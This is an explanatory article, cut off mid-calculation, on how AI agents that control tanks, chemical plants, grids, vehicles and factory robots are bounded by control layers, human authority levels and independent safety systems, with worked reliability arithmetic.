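# AI agents that act in the physical world: how plants, vehicles and energy systems bound them and contain their errors

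## What is an AI agent in a physical environment?

An AI agent in a physical environment is an AI system that reads sensors, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and carries them out through equipment such as valves, motors or brakes. It repeats this cycle continuously, with little or no human approval of each step. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Other agents run heating networks and construction machines, and in research settings they supervise simulated chemical plants or move robots according to written instructions. Their mistakes have physical effects, such as an overfull tank or a collision, that restoring a file cannot undo. Much of the engineering that limits these mistakes predates AI agents and comes from process control, machine safety and vehicle design.

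### The control loop

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic building block is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature or level. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, turns the command into a physical change. The loop is closed if the output affects the next command, and open if the settings stay the same regardless of the output.

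Take a water tank whose level must not rise above 10 m. The level stands at 9.0 m, and the drain lowers it by 0.2 m per minute. An agent sets the inflow, which is easiest to express in the same unit, metres of level per minute:

change in level per minute = inflow − 0.2

Suppose the operators want the level at 9.5 m. The agent first senses the level, and the gauge reads 9.0 m. It then decides on an inflow of 0.3 because the level has to rise by half a metre. Finally, it acts by sending a command that opens the inlet valve until the flow reaches 0.3. The level now rises by 0.1 m per minute, so a minute later the gauge reads 9.1 m and the cycle starts again. Near 9.5 m, the agent has to cut the inflow to 0.2, which matches the drain and holds the level steady. If the agent freezes after its first command, the inflow stays at 0.3 and the water reaches the 10 m limit ten minutes after the start.

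If the drain always took exactly 0.2, a timer could do this job by holding 0.3 for five minutes and then returning to 0.2. But drains clog and pumps wear out. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances like these and keep its outputs close to their setpoints.

### What separates an agent from conventional automation

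Nothing about the tank requires AI. An engineer could write a one-line rule:

inflow = 0.2 + 0.2 × (9.5 − level)

At 9.0 m the rule sets the inflow to 0.3. If a controller applies the rule once a minute, the level rises to 9.10 m, 9.18 m and then 9.24 m, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each time. The process industry began using this kind of proportional control in the 1920s and soon found that it can leave a lasting error. If the drain clogs and takes only 0.1, for example, the level settles at exactly 10 m, where the inflow is also 0.1. In the 1930s, instrument makers corrected such errors by adding a term that keeps growing as long as the error persists. Adding a further term for the rate of change gives the PID controller, which is still the standard device for holding a single flow, temperature or level.

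A conventional controller also senses, computes and acts without asking anybody, but it has no choice about how to respond. People wrote its rule and can work out beforehand what it will do at every level of the tank. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write that factory energy systems usually use fixed rules based on expert knowledge to switch boilers on and off, and PID controllers to make continuous adjustments. They consider this approach robust, but limited where many devices interact and the goals conflict.

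Formal definitions of "agent" do not separate AI agents from other systems very well. The best-known textbook definition, by Russell and Norvig, covers anything that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators, including a thermostat. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, also require the systems they review to act autonomously towards specified objectives and to have a foundation model (a large, broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) at the centre of their decision-making. This definition is precise, but it excludes most driverless cars and every small learned controller.

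A more useful test is whether somebody fixed the response to each situation in advance, though some cases are still unclear. A neural network may stay unchanged after training and give the same output for the same input every time, so in one sense its rules are fixed too. But nobody wrote those rules or can read them off the network, so engineers find out what it does by testing it, which can't cover every situation.

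### Three families of agent

**Learned controllers** come from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy (a function from the measured state to an action) by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in simulation. Lademann and colleagues examine one that ran the real heating network of a research factory, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every 180 seconds the policy receives the storage temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and similar data, and sets each of the four devices to one of three modes, giving 81 possible combinations. The reward penalises spending, temperature deviations and frequent switching. The controller ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

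**Automated driving systems** take over what the engineering society SAE calls the dynamic driving task in its standard J3016. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) explains that this task covers the real-time operational and tactical work of driving in traffic, such as braking and changing lanes, but excludes strategic decisions, such as choosing the destination. These systems differ from the other families more in their surroundings than in their technique, since they may contain learned policies or even language models. A plant operator can fence off a reactor and train everyone who goes near it, which is impossible on a public road.

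**Agents built on language or vision-language models** (the latter take images as well as text) interpret a situation in words or pictures and then choose an action. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) sort these agents by how directly the model is involved in the fast control loop. In the least direct role, the model only translates instructions and logs into a form that a controller can use. In more direct roles, it supervises by changing targets and constraints, or plans a sequence of tasks. In the most direct role, it issues the control actions itself, as vision-language-action models do when they turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Du and Chan argue that guarantees weaken with each step towards direct control, because the model's output is slow, partly random and sometimes plausible but wrong.

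*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) instead distinguishes agents that work mainly in digital systems from agents embodied in machines. This distinction can mislead about safety, because a language model that runs on a server and has no body can still move a valve by changing a single setpoint.

### The layers of industrial control

Industrial plants run on multiple loops, arranged in layers. These layers are usually described with the Purdue Model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. ISA, the professional society for automation, bases its ISA-95 standard on it. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies. The time scales come mainly from *ISA-95*, a summary of the standard by the OPC Foundation,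 an industrial software consortium.

| Level | What is there | Typical time scale | Agents at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Milliseconds upwards | None; the devices supply data and carry out commands |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers that run machines | Often under a second | Some learned controllers |
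| 2: local supervisory systems | Operator screens, control systems for one process or line | Seconds to minutes, longer in slow processes | Learned supervisors; language-model supervisors in research |
| 3: site-wide systems | Production management, data archives | Minutes to days | Language-model planners, mostly prototypes |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, logistics, company IT | Days to months | Language-model assistants and agents |

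The numbering varies. In the OPC Foundation's version, Level 0 is the physical process, so sensors and actuators move up to Level 1 and controllers to Level 2.

CISA says predictive machine learning is typically found at Levels 0 to 3 and places language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. Researchers have also put language models at lower levels. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), "manager" agents plan at the production-management tier, and "operator" agents one level below issue commands to equipment functions. Such systems are still far from normal practice. Henkel and colleagues found 88 publications in a September 2025 search, and only eight described systems at or near operational use. Helping human users was a far more common purpose than control.

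Learned controllers can work at much lower levels of control, because a small trained network computes its output quickly. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), a policy controls the height of the plasma in a fusion device. In simulation, it corrected an initial offset within 10 to 19 milliseconds. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a learned policy ran the low-level speed loop in a test on a real construction machine. When the commanded speed rose and fell by 2 m/s every 12.6 seconds, the policy lagged by about 1.3 seconds and a PID controller by 3.8 seconds. Their typical errors were 0.91 m/s and 2.35 m/s. This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's advantage, because the PID controller was a weak baseline. Simply holding the average commanded speed would have given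 an error of about 1.41 m/s.

Vehicles fit the Purdue Model badly because they carry their whole hierarchy on board, but they divide control in a similar way. One part chooses or follows a path, and faster loops below it control speed and steering. On the loader, a conventional path-following controller sent commands to the learned policy, which carried them out. This is the reverse of the arrangement in most plants.

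### Regulatory and supervisory control

The most important boundary for safety in this hierarchy is between regulatory and supervisory control. Regulatory control acts quickly to keep the process from drifting, while supervisory control decides more slowly what the process should be doing. Skogestad describes the two as connected by setpoints, which the supervisory layer chooses and the regulatory layer maintains. The tank has both layers. When the agent sets the inflow setpoint to 0.3, a local flow controller adjusts the valve many times a minute until the flow meter reads 0.3, so the agent doesn't need to know how far open the valve is.

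This works only if the layers differ enough in speed. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the upper layer should respond at least 4 times, and preferably 10 times, more slowly than the lower one, because the lower layer needs time to reach each new setpoint. After a time t, a simple loop has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance, where τ is its time constant. It covers 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. If the tank's flow loop has a time constant of 5 seconds, the flow has nearly reached its target after 20 seconds, and an agent that revises its command once a minute can treat the loop as instantaneous. An agent that revised it every 5 seconds would keep reacting to a flow still moving toward the previous target. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the layers start to interfere with each other and the process can oscillate.

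Language models are slow enough that the supervisory layer is their natural place. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, put one above the ordinary controls of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test case for decades. The regulatory loops act every 36 seconds. The model gets a turn when a new alarm sounds or every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between turns. It can move nine setpoints within limits, switch on control loops that engineers have already designed, start one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down, or do nothing. It cannot write to a valve. (A regulatory loop that acts every 36 seconds would be hopeless on a tokamak. The names of the layers describe a job, and the physics of the process sets the clock.)

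Du and Chan give a mathematical reason for preferring this arrangement. If the lower controller responds smoothly to its setpoint, a limited error in the setpoint causes only a limited error in the command. In the one-line tank rule, a setpoint that is 0.3 m too high raises the inflow by 0.06 m per minute. Du and Chan offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and they are right to be cautious, because a small error in the command can still lead to an unsafe result. A setpoint of 10.1 m, only 0.6 m too high, also changes the inflow modestly, but the regulatory loop then brings the water smoothly to 10.1 m, which is above the limit. Something other than a stable lower layer therefore has to stop bad setpoints.

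### Terms for limits and failures

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. One example is a switch that shuts a tank's inlet when the level gets too high, a job many plants give to a separate safety instrumented system. A taller tank wall also makes the tank safer, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't depend on such equipment.

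An agent's *action space* is the set of commands it can issue, and it is *bounded* when engineers limit that set in advance. If the tank agent cannot command more than 0.3, the level cannot rise faster than 0.1 m per minute as long as the drain works. A working drain is part of the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which engineers designed it to operate. The term comes from SAE's driving standard, where the conditions include place, weather and speed.

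In a *fail-safe* design, a failure leads to a harmless state, usually a stop. An inlet valve that a spring closes when the power fails is fail-safe for this tank, because the level then drops by 0.2 m a minute. The same spring would be a hazard on a tank of cooling water that a reactor depends on.

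## What do such agents control today, and with how much authority?

### A scale of authority

An agent's authority depends on what a person must do before its command reaches the equipment. Four arrangements are common. The agent can *advise*, leaving a person to carry out the action. It can *act after approval*, sending a command once somebody accepts it. It can *act with a veto*, announcing a command and sending it after a delay unless somebody cancels it. Or it can *act alone within limits*, sending a command without waiting for anyone if it lies within a range that engineers have set.

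Suppose the tank has reached 9.5 m with the inflow still at 0.3. The agent determines that the inflow should be cut to 0.2, but the operator is out of the room. If the agent can only advise or must wait for approval, the inflow stays at 0.3 and the water reaches the 10 m limit five minutes later. The level stops at 9.6 m if the agent can act after a one-minute veto period, and stays at 9.5 m if it can act alone. Requiring approval stops bad commands but also delays necessary ones, so it isn't always the cautious choice.

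Unlike a veto, which blocks one command before it takes effect, a stop button ends the agent's control after earlier commands have gone out. None of the companies below describes a veto period.

Graded scales like this one are old. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, because a system can automate one of these almost completely and leave another to people, as many of the grid tools below do.

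SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades vehicle automation from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation), according to the roles that the design gives to the user and the system. A car therefore doesn't move up a level when a driver using cruise control stops watching the road. At Levels 1 and 2, the system handles steering, speed or both while the driver supervises. At Level 3, it does all the driving, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, which includes driverless robotaxis, the system also provides its own fallback within its operational design domain, so nobody has to be ready to take over, according to EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*. The SAE scale excludes systems that only warn or inform.

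Gamer and Isaksson, in *Autonomous systems*, adapted these levels for the industries that their employer, the equipment maker ABB, supplies. Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020), in *The autonomous industrial plant*, then applied them to process plants. People remain in active control at Levels 0 to 2 and have at most a passive role at Levels 3 to 5. The match with the four kinds of authority is rough:

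| Authority | If the operator does not respond | Nearest SAE level | Nearest level in Gamer and Isaksson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing changes | None | 1 |
| Act after approval | Nothing changes | None | 3 |
| Act with a veto | The command goes out after a delay | 1 and 2, where a driver supervises | 2 |
| Act alone within limits | The command goes out at once | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

Level 3 appears twice in the last column because Gamer and Isaksson include both systems where a person confirms a proposed solution and systems where a person acts only as a fallback. This is a weakness for safety purposes, because the level number alone doesn't show whether an agent can move a valve by itself. If the operator doesn't respond, the first kind of system never sends the command, while the second sends it anyway.

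### Process plants

The best-documented AI agent in a chemical plant controls two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The job is to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which reduces the need for steam. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Staff had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional controllers.

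The agent uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers trained it on a simulator they had built from plant data. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and screens that runs the process. Then the engineers let it set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms stayed active, and so did the interlocks that automatically block dangerous actions. Operators can switch the agent off and return to ordinary control.

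The first long run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Yokogawa (2022) announced it as a world first. Nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. The operators were still nervous. In Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the run from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had a stop button, but some evidently felt they needed permission to press it.

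An improved version took over in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it ran for about a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, before ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, formally adopted it. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, said that by 2026 the agent had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. It keeps the column within 5% of its target level, and the staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

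ENEOS reports using about 40% less steam than under manual control, where people adjusted two valves every 15 minutes. Four years of routine use make the operator's figure more credible than a short trial would, but Yokogawa published or sponsored the coverage that reported it. ENEOS doesn't compare the agent head-to-head with a conventional controller or say how often the agent itself acts.

Scheuermann (2026) writes in *Autonomous plants in the fast lane* that the system learned continuously during the 2022 trial. Yokogawa, however, says that the policy learned in the simulator and that engineers replaced it with a new version after a shutdown. If a new version performs poorly, the staff can go back to the old one, which would be much harder with a controller that updated itself every day.

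FKDPP is now used more extensively at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several agents control the removal of hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. They continuously adjust the temperature, circulation rate and concentration of amine, the solvent that absorbs these gases, according to a trend report by ACHEMA, a trade fair for the process industry. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports early savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and around 5% in power, and far fewer manual interventions. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced these results, so the figures are weaker evidence than the record at Yokkaichi.

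Batch production is a harder case because products and recipes keep changing. The German chemical company Covestro reports in *AI transformation delivers measurable impact* that an autonomous line in Dormagen has run successfully since June 2024. ACHEMA describes an AI that adjusts the process on this polyester line and manages the work from order to delivery.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is harder to place on the scale. Honeywell (2026) introduced it on 9 June as a control platform that makes both "recommendations and automated decisions", after a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Its agents are meant to handle abnormal situations before they become alarms. The president of Honeywell's automation business said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but Borouge committed only to demonstrating its potential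 further and looking for opportunities to extend it.

Honeywell's only performance figure is that, in multiple pilots, the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. A simple trend line can sometimes give as much warning without any AI. Suppose a tank has an alarm at 9.8 m and the level rises steadily from 9.0 m by 0.1 m per minute. A straight line through the first two readings, taken a minute apart, predicts the alarm seven minutes ahead. Honeywell doesn't report what is needed to judge the platform, which is how many alarms it missed, how many it predicted wrongly, and how well a trend line would have done on the same data. It also doesn't report the number of automated decisions, the equipment they affected, the interval between them, or how operators can override them, so it is unclear whether Experion Cognition acts alone at Ruwais or mostly advises.

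The larger numbers from Ruwais are projections. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge's January announcement of the same project, says the results indicate the "potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs.

### Electricity grids and power plants

AI is mostly advisory in grid control rooms. TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, uses a tool named GridOptions that looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to keep lines from overloading. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision tools in any control room and says it leaves people in full control. Some suggestions involve reconnecting lines inside substations to reroute power. Simple changes of this kind could reduce congestion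 on a line by 10–20%, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), although grid operators still use them very little. GridOptions screens the options with fast power-flow calculations, so at least that step uses conventional physics software.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a similar approach, in which machine learning provides insights and recommendations and operators make the decisions. Britain's system operator, NESO, is at an earlier stage. *The Volta programme* lists the planned results of NESO's AI dispatch project as an overall design, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface.

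California's grid operator uses AI agents daily, but for paperwork. Each night they analyse more than 500 requests to take power plants or lines out of service the next day, finishing in under eight minutes, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which supplies the system. Other agents in the system answer questions about procedures and monitor critical outages. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes a comparable product that runs a utility's analysis tools and briefs its operators. Agents like these can act alone inside the software but have no authority over the grid itself.

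Swissgrid, Switzerland's national grid operator, has gone further by giving an AI tool closed-loop authority to activate *control energy*, which corrects imbalances between generation and consumption. The two must match at every moment. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how the tool, called the Optimizer, forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers on a market and activates them "fully automatically". Steiner mentions no authority to switch lines or open breakers.

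The way the Optimizer got this authority is a little worrying. Operators hardly used an earlier version that only made recommendations, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. Removing the approval step means operators no longer need to find time to consult the tool, but it doesn't show that the recommendations were good. Steiner, who works in Swissgrid's communications department, gives no error rate or figure for savings. Operators regularly check the results, but Steiner doesn't explain how they would stop a bad activation.

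The evidence on power plants is thinner. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) presents a Siemens Energy executive's view that AI there depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data. These are prerequisites, and the article does not document an agent at work. The research factory whose learned controller switched heat and power units every three minutes is a closer example, though a small one. Grid batteries cannot be placed on the scale with any confidence.

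### Factories

Humanoid robots act without anyone approving each movement, but so far they do very narrow jobs. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina, Agility Robotics' robot Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, a trip of about a minute. It works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. Agility's engineers map the site beforehand and specify the pickup point, the drop-off point and the type of object. Digit cannot detect people nearby, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The barrier would also protect people from most other faults in the robot.

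In 2025, BMW tested Figure AI's robot Figure 02 at its plant in Spartanburg, also in South Carolina. The robot picked up sheet metal parts and positioned them for welding. Torka, in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, reports that it handled more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours over ten months, or about 72 parts an hour. BMW also says that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts and ten months contain about 215 weekdays, so it can't have worked full shifts throughout. Miami Herald's *BMW doubles down on robots after a quiet US test* mentions two robots. If BMW combined their hours, the average per robot would be even lower.

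BMW gives no error rate. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs. Here's the ROI* attributes the claim of more than 99% placement accuracy to Figure AI. At 72 parts an hour, a robot with 99% accuracy would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift, which may be acceptable if the next station catches them. BMW writes that it involved its occupational safety staff early, but doesn't describe what separated workers from the robots or who could stop the robots.

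A second BMW pilot, with Hexagon's wheeled humanoid AEON, was due to start in Leipzig in summer 2026 and cover battery assembly and component manufacturing. Humanoids are still rare in factories. A McKinsey consultant told the *Wall Street Journal* that around 200 were working in them, and predicted 5 million by 2040.

### How common is closed-loop authority?

Estimates of industrial autonomy depend on who is asked. In a March 2026 report by Schneider Electric, which sells automation equipment, 400 executives of energy and chemical companies rated their own organisations at an average of 3.52 out of 5. At a November 2025 meeting of NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry, most participants put themselves at Level 2, according to ACHEMA, or between Levels 1 and 2, according to Scheuermann. The two groups used different scales, but the specialists who run the equipment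 probably know it better. Olaf Abel of the chemical company BASF told the meeting that basic automation is often insufficient, and that investment is high while savings are not always obvious.

A high score on the scale in Schneider's report doesn't require AI either. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, illustrates Level 4 with a system that detects an imminent pump failure and switches to the standby pump. A few lines of conventional logic can do everything except the prediction.

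Conventional controllers have had closed-loop authority for a century. AI agents now normally have it in driverless taxi fleets, and they have it in some data-centre cooling systems. They rarely have it in chemical plants, where the documented cases concern single columns, units or production lines. They generally lack it in grid control rooms, though Swissgrid is an exception. Henkel and colleagues' review includes few operational systems, which suggests that language models almost never have direct authority over equipment in routine operation.

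No operator here reports giving an agent authority over the protective equipment. ACHEMA describes functional safety as a separate layer even in an autonomous plant, and Sakura says that at Yokkaichi "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". But Yokogawa's *What is IA2IA?* describes a final stage of autonomy in which the autonomous systems are themselves responsible for all safety-critical functions. The company calls this stage highly idealised, and its customers have so far kept safety-critical functions separate from the autonomous systems.

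## Why is physical autonomy harder to make safe than a software workflow?

Chemical plants put separate protective equipment around an agent that moves valves, but few companies would do the same for an agent that processes invoices. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a digital agent directly changes information, while a physical agent takes part in changing physical states. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), researchers at Grid Robotics list limited reaction time, mechanical limits, unpredictable changes in the environment and irreversible consequences as constraints on the physical agent.

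An agent that processes invoices and an agent that runs a chemical reactor could use the same model and make mistakes equally often, but the reactor agent's mistakes can do more harm before somebody corrects them.

### Actions that cannot be taken back

If the invoice agent sends a payment instruction and gets no reply, it can send the instruction again, because a well-built payment system recognises the invoice number and ignores the duplicate. But if the reactor agent orders 100 litres of a reactant, gets no confirmation and repeats the command, the valve may deliver another 100 litres. In a reaction that gives off heat, a double dose can heat the mixture faster than the cooling system can cool it, and no later command can remove the reactant.

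The remedy is to measure before retrying. *Physical AI* says the agent must verify the actual outcome, not only that it issued a command, a requirement it describes as less prominent in purely digital settings. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* splits the check into four questions: whether the equipment accepted the request, whether it has finished, whether the physical effect occurred, and whether the result meets the user's aim. A yes to the first two doesn't guarantee the third, since a robot's grasping software may report success while the cup is still on the shelf. After cancelling a command, the agent must also confirm that the movement has stopped before it sends a conflicting command.

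Irreversibility comes in degrees. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes it proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. If the tank is at 9.0 m, draining at its usual 0.2 m per minute, and the agent wrongly sets the inflow to 0.5 m per minute for three minutes, the level rises to 9.9 m. Even with the inlet fully closed, the drain then needs four and a half minutes to bring it back. Another twenty seconds of the mistake would have brought the water to the 10 m limit. Past that point, undoing the mistake requires a clean-up rather than a few minutes of draining, and any death it causes can't be undone.

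### Deadlines and imperfect sensors

An invoice may be due in 30 days, and the agent can stop halfway through and resume tomorrow. The tank agent's deadline depends on the level and on its own last command:

minutes left = (10 − level) / (inflow − 0.2)

At 9.4 m with an inflow of 0.5, the tank reaches its limit in two minutes. Unlike an invoice, the water level keeps changing while a language model computes an answer. Du and Chan treat this computing time as a delay in the control loop, and a call that times out as a lost message, after which the controller keeps using the last value. If the tank agent asks a remote model for the next setpoint and the call times out after three minutes, the inflow stays at 0.5 and the water reaches the limit a minute before the timeout. An answer after 90 seconds would arrive in time, but it would be based on a level of 9.4 m when the water had already risen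 to 9.85 m.

The invoice agent can also read the company's ledger directly, whereas the tank agent knows the level only through a gauge. Suppose the gauge sticks at 9.2 m while the inflow is 0.3. The agent sees that the level has stopped rising and increases the inflow to 0.5, which is reasonable given the reading. The real level now climbs by 0.3 m per minute and reaches 10 m in two minutes and 40 seconds, while the gauge still shows 9.2. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small perception errors can cascade into unsafe actions. One way this happens is through feedback, when the agent increases the inflow because it sees no effect from the water already flowing in.

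A ledger can also be wrong, because suppliers send incorrect invoices and fraudsters send forged ones. But an agent that processes invoices can hold a payment while it checks, whereas a tank keeps filling while the agent controlling it checks.

### Rare conditions, linked units and shared software

Operators keep a plant away from dangerous states, so its records contain few examples of them. CISA and its partner agencies note that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in training data from industrial sites. A tank policy trained on a year in which the drain always removed 0.2 and the level never passed 9.6 m might learn to hold the inflow at 0.2 when the level is 9.5 m. If the drain then clogs and removes only 0.1, the level rises by 0.1 m per minute and reaches the limit in five minutes, unless the policy happens to cut the inflow at levels outside its training data. Engineers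 can add a clogged drain to the simulator, but only if they think of it. An invoice agent also gets unusual cases, such as a bill in an unknown currency, but it can queue the bill for a person, and the problem doesn't get worse during the wait.

The units of a plant also often feed straight into each other, without the queues that separate the steps of an office workflow. Suppose the tank has an emergency drain that empties into a second tank of the same size, which stands at 9.4 m with its own inflow and drain in balance. An agent sees the first tank filling too fast and opens the emergency drain. This protects the first tank, but the second now rises by 0.3 m per minute and reaches its limit in two minutes. CISA lists cascading failure from tighter coupling among the risks of AI that isn't reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

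Shared software can also make machines fail together when no pipe connects them. Suppose a company runs the same agent on 200 tanks, and an update makes it treat readings in metres as feet. A level of 9.5 m now looks like 2.9 m, so all 200 agents open their inlets on the same night. Two hundred human operators would also make mistakes, but different ones on different days. If each tank had its own 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, the company would expect about two faulty tanks a year and could plan for them. If one shared fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average is still two tanks a year, but all 200 fail together about once a century, with no failures in the other years. Driverless taxi fleets have had faults of this kind.

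A bad update is harder to reverse in a physical system than in software, though it can spread a fault widely in both. If an update to an invoice agent affects every customer at once, the software company can restore yesterday's version and records. Restoring the old version of a tank agent doesn't move the water back. Physical equipment also outlasts the models inside it. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, point out that models, prompts and tools change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years or decades. Operators who update often have to repeat certification and end up with a fleet of mixed versions, while those who don't are left with ageing software.

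### How rare dangerous errors have to be

Safety engineers grade a protective function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The grades come from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment. In IEC 61511, the version for process plants, IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives these bands:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use |
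|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as the tank's high-level switch, and the right-hand column is for equipment that runs continuously.

Suppose the tank agent makes one decision a minute, and one decision in 10,000 is a dangerous error:

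60 × 1/10,000 = 0.006 dangerous errors per hour

This comes to about 53 errors a year, or one a week. An invoice agent that got 99.99% of its decisions right would be good software, but with the same record, the tank agent's dangerous error rate is 6,000 times the upper end of the SIL 2 band, 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach that rate on its own, it could make only one dangerous error in 60 million decisions. SILs apply to safety functions, not agents, so the band is only a comparison here.

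Even for a conventional controller, IEC doesn't allow engineers to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, unless the company has built the controller to the safety standard. The agent's rate is 600 times higher than that.

The usual answer is to put a separate protective layer behind the agent. If the layer fails once in 1,000 demands, an overflow needs both a dangerous error and a failed layer:

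0.006 × 1/1,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is one overflow in about 19 years. This is a large improvement, but the rate falls in the SIL 1 band and is six times too high for SIL 2. Reaching SIL 2 requires either a layer that fails less than once in 6,000 demands or an additional layer. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. Given time to act, such an operator would catch nine in ten of the remaining cases and bring the rate down to 6 × 10⁻⁷, inside the SIL 2 band.

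The multiplication doesn't suit this agent, because HSE uses a chance of failure per demand only for equipment that has to act at most once a year, and this agent would need its protective layer every week. Once a shut-off valve seizes, it stays seized and can't stop the next dangerous error, which will usually come before a yearly test finds the fault. The overflow rate then depends on how often valves seize and hardly at all on how often the agent errs. The multiplication does work for a layer that has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time, such as a program that occasionally misjudges a command.

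A figure like one in 10,000 is also less dependable for software than for a valve, because software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to a given input, and that its errors look random only because its inputs arrive at random from its surroundings. The error rate therefore depends on both the agent and its plant, and it can change when the plant does. The errors may also come in bunches. An agent that mishandles a clogged drain could make most of its 53 yearly errors during the one hour when the drain is clogged.

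### Why independence carries the result

Multiplying the two figures is legitimate only if the layer fails no more often during the agent's errors than at other times. Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's dangerous errors has a cause that also defeats the layer, such as a stuck gauge that both of them read. The layer misses all of those errors and one in a thousand of the rest:

0.006 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

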